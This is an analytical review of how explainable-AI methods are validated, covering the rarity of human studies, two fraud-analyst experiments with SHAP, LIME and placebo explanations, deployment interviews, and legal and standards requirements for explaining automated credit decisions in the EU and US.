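Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human evaluation. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some kind of study with people.

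The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". It did not count "user study" or "participants". The abstract of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the required combinations. The search would also miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text.

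Reviews that searched differently found more user studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* searched five databases, examined more than 1,300 papers in full and included 82 healthcare user studies, all with a working AI model. It seems unlikely that researchers in all fields had produced only 128 user studies.

The denominators differ as well. Suh and colleagues divided by every paper that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, which would include papers that only applied an existing method to a scientific problem. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a new method at leading conferences, and found user studies in 22% of them. In smaller reviews that Suh and colleagues cite, the share ranges from none of 23 workshop papers to 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search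 had missed nine out of ten studies, their share would still be only 7%. That fairly supports their general conclusion that human testing is uncommon, but not the figure in their title.

Many of the existing studies provide weak evidence. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. In the healthcare review, 51% of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

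Such small groups make appropriate reliance particularly hard to measure. For a test with 20 medical images, Stumpf and colleagues suggest that the model should be wrong on about three, because more errors could quickly destroy the participants' trust. Sixteen doctors would then have 48 chances to overrule a wrong answer. If they did so 60% of the time, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, even if every decision were independent. With a study of this size, researchers could easily miss the benefit of an explanation that helped doctors catch a tenth more errors.

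### Should studies with people be the standard?

Suh and colleagues call human testing the "gold standard" for claims of explainability and compare it to clinical trials. They argue that developers shouldn't release explanation methods they have never tested on users, just as a company can't sell a drug only because the biology looks promising.

People can be persuaded by false explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. If explanations were judged by trust, the misleading ones would score higher. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a classifier whose meaningless explanations help people spot its errors, which suggests that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful.

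The comparison with medicine helps answer part of this objection. A good drug trial measures whether patients recover, not whether they liked the drug, and it includes a placebo group. A study of explanations can likewise count how many of the model's errors people catch, and compare useful explanations with empty ones. Persuasive but false explanations should usually do badly when the measure is errors caught.

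The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a drug can be worth taking even if nobody knows how it works, while an explanation is supposed to describe how the model works. A loan officer might catch more errors with an explanation that misdescribes the network, and the bank might reasonably be satisfied. But a lawyer who used the same explanation as evidence of discrimination would be making a false claim about the network.

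The evidence needed depends on what the explanation is for. Stumpf and colleagues want researchers to check faithfulness and stability before testing explanations on users. For audits, they ask whether the auditor really understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful and stable and cover enough cases; they consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. For a tool that helps people decide, performance is usually the main goal. In some scientific work, Suh and colleagues see less need to study how well people understand a discovered principle, because experts can check it directly.

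## The shortage of documented deployments

When an explanation is meant to help people decide, the natural test of a metric is whether its scores predict better decisions. Suppose the bank scores several explanation methods with a deletion test, then counts how many of the network's errors its loan officers catch with each method. If the officers catch more errors with the methods that score well, the bank can choose future methods by score and skip the expensive trial. If they don't, the score may still measure something, but the bank can't use it to choose a method.

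A single trial will rarely show whether the score predicts the errors caught. With five methods, the correlation between the two has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 0.44 with 20 methods, but few organisations will try that many on their own staff, so researchers need records from many places to combine the results.

Laboratory experiments can supply some of the results, but people doing a real job know their field, see the actual mix of easy and hard cases, work under time pressure and can pass a difficult case to a colleague. Any of these conditions can change whether an explanation helps.

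### What a record has to contain

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) lists four requirements for testing whether an explanation method is useful in practice: a real task with a measure of success that reflects the organisation's goals, real data, users who do the job, and a study design that can isolate what the explanation adds. Checking a metric also requires that other researchers be able to score the same explanations.

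| What to record | Example for the loan model | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Six loan officers with 2 to 15 years in the job | Novices and experts may use the same explanation differently |
| Task | Approve, refuse or refer applications that score near 0.60 | Explanations may help only with some decisions |
| Model | Type of network, and how often it errs on these applications | The value of overruling a model depends on how often it is wrong |
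| Explanation method | SHAP with its settings and baseline, and the explanations themselves | Without them, nobody can compute a metric afterwards |
| Comparison | The score without an explanation, and the score with a placebo | Otherwise the model gets mixed up with its explanation |
| Outcome | Bad loans, wrongly refused applicants, minutes per application | This is what the metric is supposed to predict |
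| Failures | Explanations that came too late, misled officers or went unread | A record of successes alone flatters every metric |

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists used data from past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But the experiment did not test them with the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

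### Fraud analysts in 2021

Two experiments on credit card fraud come closest to fully documenting a deployment. For the first, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues studied a large online retailer that scores each payment for fraud risk using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and human analysts decide the rest.

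Three professional analysts reviewed past payments from this middle band. They first saw the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and billing email. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they saw the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. The explanations came from LIME or from one of two methods for tree-based models, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP. All three had the same format so that analysts would react to the content and not the design.

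| Condition | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

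The score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to 51%. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so this was hardly better than chance. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but none of the improvements over the score alone was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

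They also recorded what the explanations were like, which few such studies do. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. SHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107. Analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. Yet they agreed most when they used it, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the score alone, the kappa was −0.02. The reported percentages of agreement suggest that all three analysts reviewed only ten to thirteen of the same payments, so these kappas deserve little weight.

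### The same analysts a second time

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments new to each analyst. They changed the design to match the analysts' ordinary work. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate in the middle band, and analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it. Each condition had 500 payments.

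There were also two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed features picked at random from those the model used. In the other, it listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the card number.

The main measure of success was now money. Amarasinghe and colleagues call it percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With their estimates filled in, and $v_i$ as the value of payment $i$, it is

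$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8 \sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}} v_i \; + \; 3 \sum_{\text{approved fraud}} v_i}{4 \sum_{\text{all legitimate}} v_i}.$$

A legitimate purchase of $100 counts as $400, because the customer should bring in another $300 in later purchases. Blocking it costs $80 on average: $50 because half of blocked customers don't pay another way, and $30 because one in ten never comes back. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Missing a fraud therefore costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same size.

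| Condition | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision | Without the escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
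| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

This time the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. SHAP then slowed them down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both statistically significant at the experiment's 10% level. LIME's 6-second slowdown was not significant. No explanation method detectably improved regret or accuracy, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

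The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with LIME, and said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone. They noticed that the placebo explanations were poor, and rated the information lower than when they had no explanation. Neither reaction visibly affected their decisions. If the retailer had asked the analysts which version they preferred, it would probably have chosen explanations.

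The times in the table include a 600-second penalty for each escalated payment, to account for the senior colleague's work. The last column subtracts this penalty to show the analysts' own time. Most of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts became only about 6 seconds faster. SHAP and TreeInterpreter still added 10 or 11 seconds to their own time per payment, so the finding that explanations slowed them down doesn't depend on the penalty.

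The result may depend, however, on the order in which the analysts saw the explanation methods, which started with SHAP and ended with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that explanations that made no sense were not worth using and that reviewing was much faster without them. Another checked each explanation against the data and expected to speed up as trust grew. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

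The evidence about fraud caught is weaker than the evidence about speed. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That drop would be serious if real, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a real harm of this size, or a real benefit.

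### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as dramatically different from those of the earlier experiment, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment detected a benefit from adding explanations to the score. The larger reversal was in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by 6 in the second.

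The switch from accuracy to money can't explain that reversal, because both experiments reported accuracy. The share of fraudulent payments directly affects accuracy. When 85% of payments are legitimate, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the second experiment but catches no fraud. If the analysts in that experiment had blocked the same shares of fraudulent and legitimate payments in a sample that was half fraudulent, they would have been about 65% accurate with the details alone, 69% with the score, and 64% or 65% with real explanations. The score would still have been best, whereas it was worst in 2021.

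So the analysts must have used the score differently, or one of the results was largely due to chance. A realistic mix of payments may have suited the habits they had formed at work. They could also now escalate the hardest cases, and they had already taken part in one experiment with the same score. Because all this changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed without an experiment that changes only the share of fraud or only the option to escalate.

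The effects of some other design changes are easier to trace. Counting money made the score's benefit smaller. The score improved accuracy by 5.6 points but regret by only 0.6, because it mainly stopped analysts from blocking honest customers, which is the cheaper mistake. The weights behind this result are estimates, but the researchers tried many other combinations and never found a significant difference in regret between conditions. The larger samples made it possible to detect a difference of 14 seconds. The placebos showed that analysts did about as well with a list of irrelevant facts as with SHAP.

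Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with SHAP, even though any sensible measure of faithfulness would score a random list of features far below SHAP. A faithfulness score would therefore not have predicted how much money the analysts lost. Neither paper scored the methods for faithfulness, but if the retailer has kept the 2,500 real and placebo explanations from the second experiment, it could compute any metric for each one and check whether good scores went with correct decisions.

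The two experiments covered one task, and it may be an unfavourable one, because the analysts saw only payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Explanations of such predictions may contain little useful information. The experiments also tested only one kind of explanation, feature attributions. Together they fill a few cells of one row in the large table of tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined.

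### What interviews and project reports record

Organisations use explanations far more often than they run experiments on them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 described how their organisations used them. The most common users were machine-learning engineers, who mainly used them to find faults in models. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by a decision.

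Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail, giving the model's purpose, the type of explanation, who uses it and how the organisation judges it. One is a model of loan repayment whose feature attributions go to loan officers. In this case and two others, the criterion is completeness, which apparently means the sum rule, since the list cites the paper that introduced SHAP. Exact Shapley values satisfy the sum rule by design, so passing the test doesn't show whether loan officers make better decisions. The other five uses rely on faithfulness, sensitivity or a measure of distance. The list includes no results on people's decisions, so it shows which metrics organisations use but can't validate any of them.

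The interviews are more useful on failures. One organisation wanted to explain insurance premiums by showing drivers which past drivers had most influenced their price. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same extreme cases, which affected every price but were unlike the drivers receiving the explanations. Another organisation preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME gave explanations that people did not expect. That preference was based on plausibility, and LIME's explanations may still have described the model accurately.

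Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, held 36 interviews at the engineering company Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. They asked whether explanations help with tasks such as testing, monitoring and talking to experts in the field. Interviewees said, for example, that explanations can point to features whose data quality should be checked. These answers describe where people expect a benefit, but validating a metric would require a count, such as the number of faulty sensors that engineers found with each explanation method.

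For the most recent of these studies, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explanations for language software, most of them in industry. Eleven of the 15 (73%) reported low satisfaction with current methods. The interviewees also disagreed about what explainability means and had trouble judging the quality of explanations. These findings support both of the usual accounts of why metrics are lacking, but satisfaction is not an outcome that a metric could be checked against, as the fraud analysts' ratings showed.

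A project at ScottishPower Renewables could have produced such an outcome. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses about 1,400 features to predict when a turbine's brake pad will fail. Engineers decide whether to send technicians up the tower, which is expensive and potentially dangerous. Five screens help them decide, including one that shows SHAP values and one that shows similar past cases.

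From their earlier work on software for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, Zytek and colleagues concluded that formal user studies take too much of people's time and miss much of what happens in real decisions. They planned instead to track figures the company already uses for one to three months after launch and compare them with similar earlier periods. They had not yet begun when they wrote their paper.

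Their plan shows how hard it is to get an informative outcome from live use. They considered three figures:

- Total downtime is close to what the company cares about, but so many things affect it that the contribution of the new screens would be hard to isolate.
- Brake pad failures are more specific, but only about one a month occurs across all turbines. Even if a three-month trial had none at all, chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time.
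- The share of alerts that engineers investigate further is the figure they found most promising. It is easy to count, but it measures whether engineers follow the model and not whether they are right to.

The comparison with earlier periods also can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model, because both would be new. To validate a metric, the company would have to give some engineers the alerts without explanations, or switch between explanation methods from week to week.

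### What a reader can check in a reported audit

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, reports something that the other records lack, a metric followed through a year of live use and up to a regulator's audit. The system is a bank-style fraud model that handles 50,000 transactions a day. Each week, a sample of 500 decisions received a quality score

$$Q = 0.5\,\text{EC} + 0.3\,\text{CMC} + 0.2\,\text{TS},$$

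where EC is how much of a prediction the top eight SHAP features account for, CMC is how well SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of features, and TS is how similar the explanations of similar decisions stay from week to week. The "Explainability Debt Score" is the share of decisions whose best available explanation has a $Q$ below 0.75. It stood at 0.23 on the day of the audit, and Pathak concludes that one could have predicted the failed audit six months earlier.

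Because *TRACE* prints the figures, a reader can test them against each other, and several don't fit:

- The score supposedly rose by 0.008 a week. In the table of results it rises from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, which is about 0.0024 a week. At the stated rate it would have reached 0.52.
- The system supposedly breached its limit of 0.25 in week 52, close to the predicted date. But 0.23 is below 0.25.
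- Transactions above $10,000 supposedly made up 12% of the volume and accounted for 0.18 of the 0.23, with 62% of them falling short. But 62% of 12% is only 0.07. These transactions also made up at least 40% of the weekly sample, but 62% of 40% is 0.25, more than the whole score.
- The introduction says that nobody was measuring the quality of explanations before the audit. The description of methods says that weekly measurement started at launch.

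Typing errors or unstated adjustments might account for some of this, but readers can't check because the firm is anonymous and the paper comes without data or code. The paper doesn't quote the auditors' findings or give results for the monthly reviews in which experts were supposed to say whether they accepted the explanations. Pathak has applied for a patent on parts of the framework, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

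Even consistent figures would not have validated the score, because one audit provides only one outcome. A score that rises steadily before a single bad event may have nothing to do with it. Testing whether the score predicts anything would require several systems with different scores, and auditors who judged their explanations without knowing those scores. Agreement between SHAP and LIME, which makes up 30% of $Q$, is also weak evidence that either is faithful.

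### Why records are scarce

Confidentiality affects nearly every record described here. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not name the retailer so that they could discuss the results in detail. Some organisations asked Bhatt and colleagues to leave them out of the acknowledgements as well as the text. Decker and colleagues promised anonymity and printed no direct quotations, and Dhaini and colleagues withheld their transcripts because the interviewees had agreed only to anonymous publication. As a result, readers can't resolve even small discrepancies, such as whether nine or ten of those 15 interviewees worked in industry.

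Companies have understandable reasons not to document their deployments publicly. Explanations can reveal how a model works or who is in its training data, a concern that three organisations raised with Bhatt and colleagues. Publishing the features used to decide fraud cases would also help fraudsters. Anonymity lets companies share some results they would otherwise keep secret, but it prevents other researchers from asking for the model and computing a new metric on it.

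Another obstacle is finding experts, which seems harder than paying for their time. In the second fraud experiment, reviewing all 3,500 payments took the three analysts about 45 hours in total, or 15 hours each, a modest expense for a large retailer. But they were the only analysts available, which ruled out comparing separate groups. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews. Someone also has to connect the explanation method to a working system, get permission to use real data and wait until the true outcomes are known.

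Two further causes are plausible but have less evidence. One is that companies don't have to report how well their explanations work. Most of the people Decker and colleagues interviewed thought that standards for AI were absent, bad or too lax, but this was in 2023 and concerned AI generally. A company whose explanations are useless has little reason to publish that finding. The fraud experiments are an exception, since employees of Feedzai, the fraud-detection company involved, helped write both papers.

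Documented deployments may also be scarce because researchers get little credit for them. Most of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed proposed a new method. This is consistent with novelty being rewarded, but it doesn't show that reviewers reject reports from practice. Researchers may find it easier to write a new method than to get access to an organization such as a bank.

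If successes are easier to publish than failures, the existing records are also a biased sample. A metric might then seem to predict success because the deployments that failed despite a high score were never published.

### Few cases or scattered ones?

The gap between Suh and colleagues' count and the healthcare review suggests that some of the scarcity comes from where people look. For example, the experiment that tested heatmaps on clinicians appeared in a medical journal, so a computer scientist who reads only machine-learning conference papers could easily miss it. It meets most of the requirements for a usable record because it had professional users, a comparison with the model's predictions alone and a clear outcome.

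Most such studies with professionals are not deployments. The clinicians, for example, read descriptions of patients but treated nobody. Amarasinghe and colleagues knew of only a handful of evaluations in which experts did their real task, and found design flaws in those they discussed. Yet explanations were already fairly common in live use by 2020, judging from interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. Very few records describe experiments with professionals in a live deployment.

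One reason for the shortage may be that so many deployed explanations serve engineers. A useful outcome to measure for them would be how many faults they find and how quickly, which is quite different from the outcome for a loan officer. An engineering team could record this easily and without involving customers. The results would help validate metrics for debugging, but would help little with metrics for explanations that customers receive.

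### Would more cases help without a shared definition?

Counting the money that fraud analysts lost did not require a definition of explanation, so researchers could test whether a metric predicts useful explanations before they agree on one.

The cases would not all need the same outcome. Suppose each organisation tries two explanation methods and finds that one clearly works better, by whatever standard matters there. Researchers could then check whether a metric gave that method the higher score. A metric no better than chance would be right in all of five cases about 3% of the time, and in at least nine of ten about 1% of the time, so even ten good records could tell researchers a lot. An organisation could keep its model and data secret by computing the scores itself from a shared implementation and publishing only the scores and the outcomes.

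The difficulty is finding cases where one explanation method clearly works better than another. No method clearly did in the fraud experiments, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations. When every method fails, the results can show that a metric wrongly predicted a benefit, but not which of two metrics is better at picking a good method. To compare metrics, researchers would have to find tasks where explanations make a difference, and those may be uncommon.

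The lack of a definition does more harm when the record is vague. If several of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed reported that a method had "improved explainability", they would probably mean different things, and nobody could combine their reports. Recording what people did and what happened would fix this, and it doesn't require a theory of explanation.

More documented deployments would help least with measuring faithfulness, because decisions can improve even when an explanation describes the model inaccurately. A hundred records of loan officers who caught more errors would support a metric of usefulness to them, but not one of faithfulness.

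## Legal duties and technical standards

The law requires some organisations to explain automated decisions, even though there is no agreed metric for explanations. If an applicant is refused and complains, a judge or regulator has to decide whether the reasons she received were good enough.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The company had told her that it gave certain facts about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score that suggested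 very good credit, which did not explain why the operator had refused her.

When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court had to decide what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list included the facts about CK that went into the score, the formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different facts get the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores the company had calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check this information.

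That court put its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

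"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be understandable. A counterfactual can meet both requirements, so the judges arrived at the one type of explanation that researchers can already define precisely and check. They did not say which counterfactual to give. Suppose the refused applicant would have got the loan either with €9,000 of debt or with an address two streets away, in a different postcode. A bank that mentions only the debt has told her something true. The judgment requires that she can understand which of her data the bank used, so the bank should mention the postcode somewhere, but the judgment doesn't specify how much of the postcode's influence the bank has to reveal.

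The judges also had to reconcile different language versions of the law. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch version, relevance in the Romanian and importance in the Spanish. They treated these meanings as complementary. That settles what the law requires, but it makes it harder to measure whether an explanation complies, because an explanation can be relevant without being useful to the person who gets it.

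The Austrian court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision was based on the information she received. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that her right to check her personal data comes from another part of the same article, and did not require companies to supply the means of checking the explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore have an expert run the formula on CK's data even if CK never sees the formula. This would test whether the explanation is faithful, but a judge who found a small discrepancy would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

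### Two articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that built the system, must make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and which metrics show this, but for explanations they only have to describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the Act has no such provision for explanations.

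Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give them this right, so it matters mostly when a person makes the decision with a system's help. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 0.46, reads the file and refuses the loan. The bank could say that the score was one of three things she considered and that she refused because of the level of debt. This explanation arguably satisfies Article 86 without giving a faithful account of anything inside the network.

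The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

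Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and lawmakers postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a bank that keeps its present network unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR if the network alone made the decision. A court may read these provisions differently.

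The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for certain systems, order operators to provide explanations relating to those systems. Here too, the law does not define what makes an explanation adequate.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. In effect, the regulation prohibits the kind of placebo explanation researchers use in experiments.

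The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too short. An applicant may therefore learn less from a faithful reason than from the counterfactual the European judges had in mind.

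The commentary also gives two methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a bank adds up points and requires a total of 85:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
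|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 26 | 6 | 38 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 27 | 12 | 29 | 14 |
| Years in the job | 10 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Income | 25 | 22 | none | 24 | none |
| Total | 70 | 87 | | 104 | |

The applicant's main problem is the missed payment if the bank compares her with applicants who just passed, and her debt if it compares her with all applicants. The regulation allows both comparisons, so lawmakers have in effect accepted two baseline inputs. Both comparisons give the same explanation if the bank lists both reasons, which is an advantage of asking for a short list instead of a ranking.

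A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar". This test is the closest any of these laws comes to a metric, because it compares an explanation with a known reference. But the commentary doesn't define similarity, and whether results count as similar can depend on the measure of agreement used. The commentary's methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network combines the factors, so the lender must first divide the score among them, and attribution methods divide it differently.

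The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist if the listed reasons don't fit. The Bureau did not specify in either circular what evidence would count as validation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so its guidance is a less stable basis for planning than the law. Lenders' duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and does not depend on whether either circular remains in force.

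| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it must cover | Test of adequacy | Metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied to CK | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Concise, intelligible, and enough to contest the decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | How to interpret and use the output | "Sufficiently transparent" | None for explanations |
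| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | None |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | The principal reasons | Specific and accurate | None, but other methods must give "substantially similar" results |

### Definitions from standards bodies

Legislators often leave such details to standards bodies, but three years ago the standards were not ready either. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents and standards produced since 2018 by the EU, the United States and Britain. They found that policies often relied on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations", and thought this might partly reflect the lack of consensus on what a valid explanation is. In many documents it was unclear whether "end-users" meant the system's users or the people who receive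 the explanation, who might be applicants, developers or auditors.

The duty to explain was itself uncertain while the AI Act was being drafted. A committee of the European Parliament proposed a right to an explanation in September 2022, but national governments left it out of the draft they agreed that November. The final Act restored such a right in Article 86. Legislators did not add a way to score explanations at any stage.

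The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the explanation is "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- Explanation accuracy: it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or the system's process.
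- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST separates faithfulness from understanding, as researchers recommend. Its principles don't require a particular score or define "confident enough" numerically. Nannini and colleagues found that little of this work made it into NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, which covers explainability only briefly. NIST's documents are also voluntary.

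The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, published a vocabulary for AI in 2022. This vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as the ability to express "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. Standards committees in many countries worked on the text, so the definition could be considered agreed, at least formally. It does not determine a metric, because its users still have to decide what makes a factor important, and tests that remove factors can give opposite answers to tests that keep only those factors.

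ISO/IEC TS 6254 deals with explainability in more detail. Nannini and colleagues, writing while it was still a draft, described it as covering explanation methods for different groups, such as companies, policy makers and end users. ISO published it in 2025 as a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Its title refers to "objectives and approaches". Such a catalogue can help an organisation decide what its users need, but it doesn't set requirements that a system must meet. The engineering association IEEE planned to go further. One of its groups was drafting a guide to explainable AI, and another was drafting requirements that a system must meet to count as explainable. Nannini and colleagues saw these separate efforts as a sign of poor coordination.

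In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing a harmonised standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. If such a standard included a minimum deletion score, for instance, a provider could reach that score and leave it to the authorities to show that the explanations were inadequate.

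### A card for documenting metrics

Gipiškis and Kurasova would standardise the documentation of metrics and leave the choice of metric open. They see missing documentation as a main cause of the trouble, and one that researchers can fix. Their card is modelled on model cards, which describe what an AI model does and for whom. Researchers who propose a new metric would fill in twelve fields:

| Part of the card | Fields |
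|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target properties, level of evaluation (without people, with people, or with experts in deployment) |
| Scope | Models and data covered, assumptions |
| Validation | Available code, validation evidence, gaming risk, known failure cases |
| Relationships | Related metrics, what to do when they disagree, limitations |

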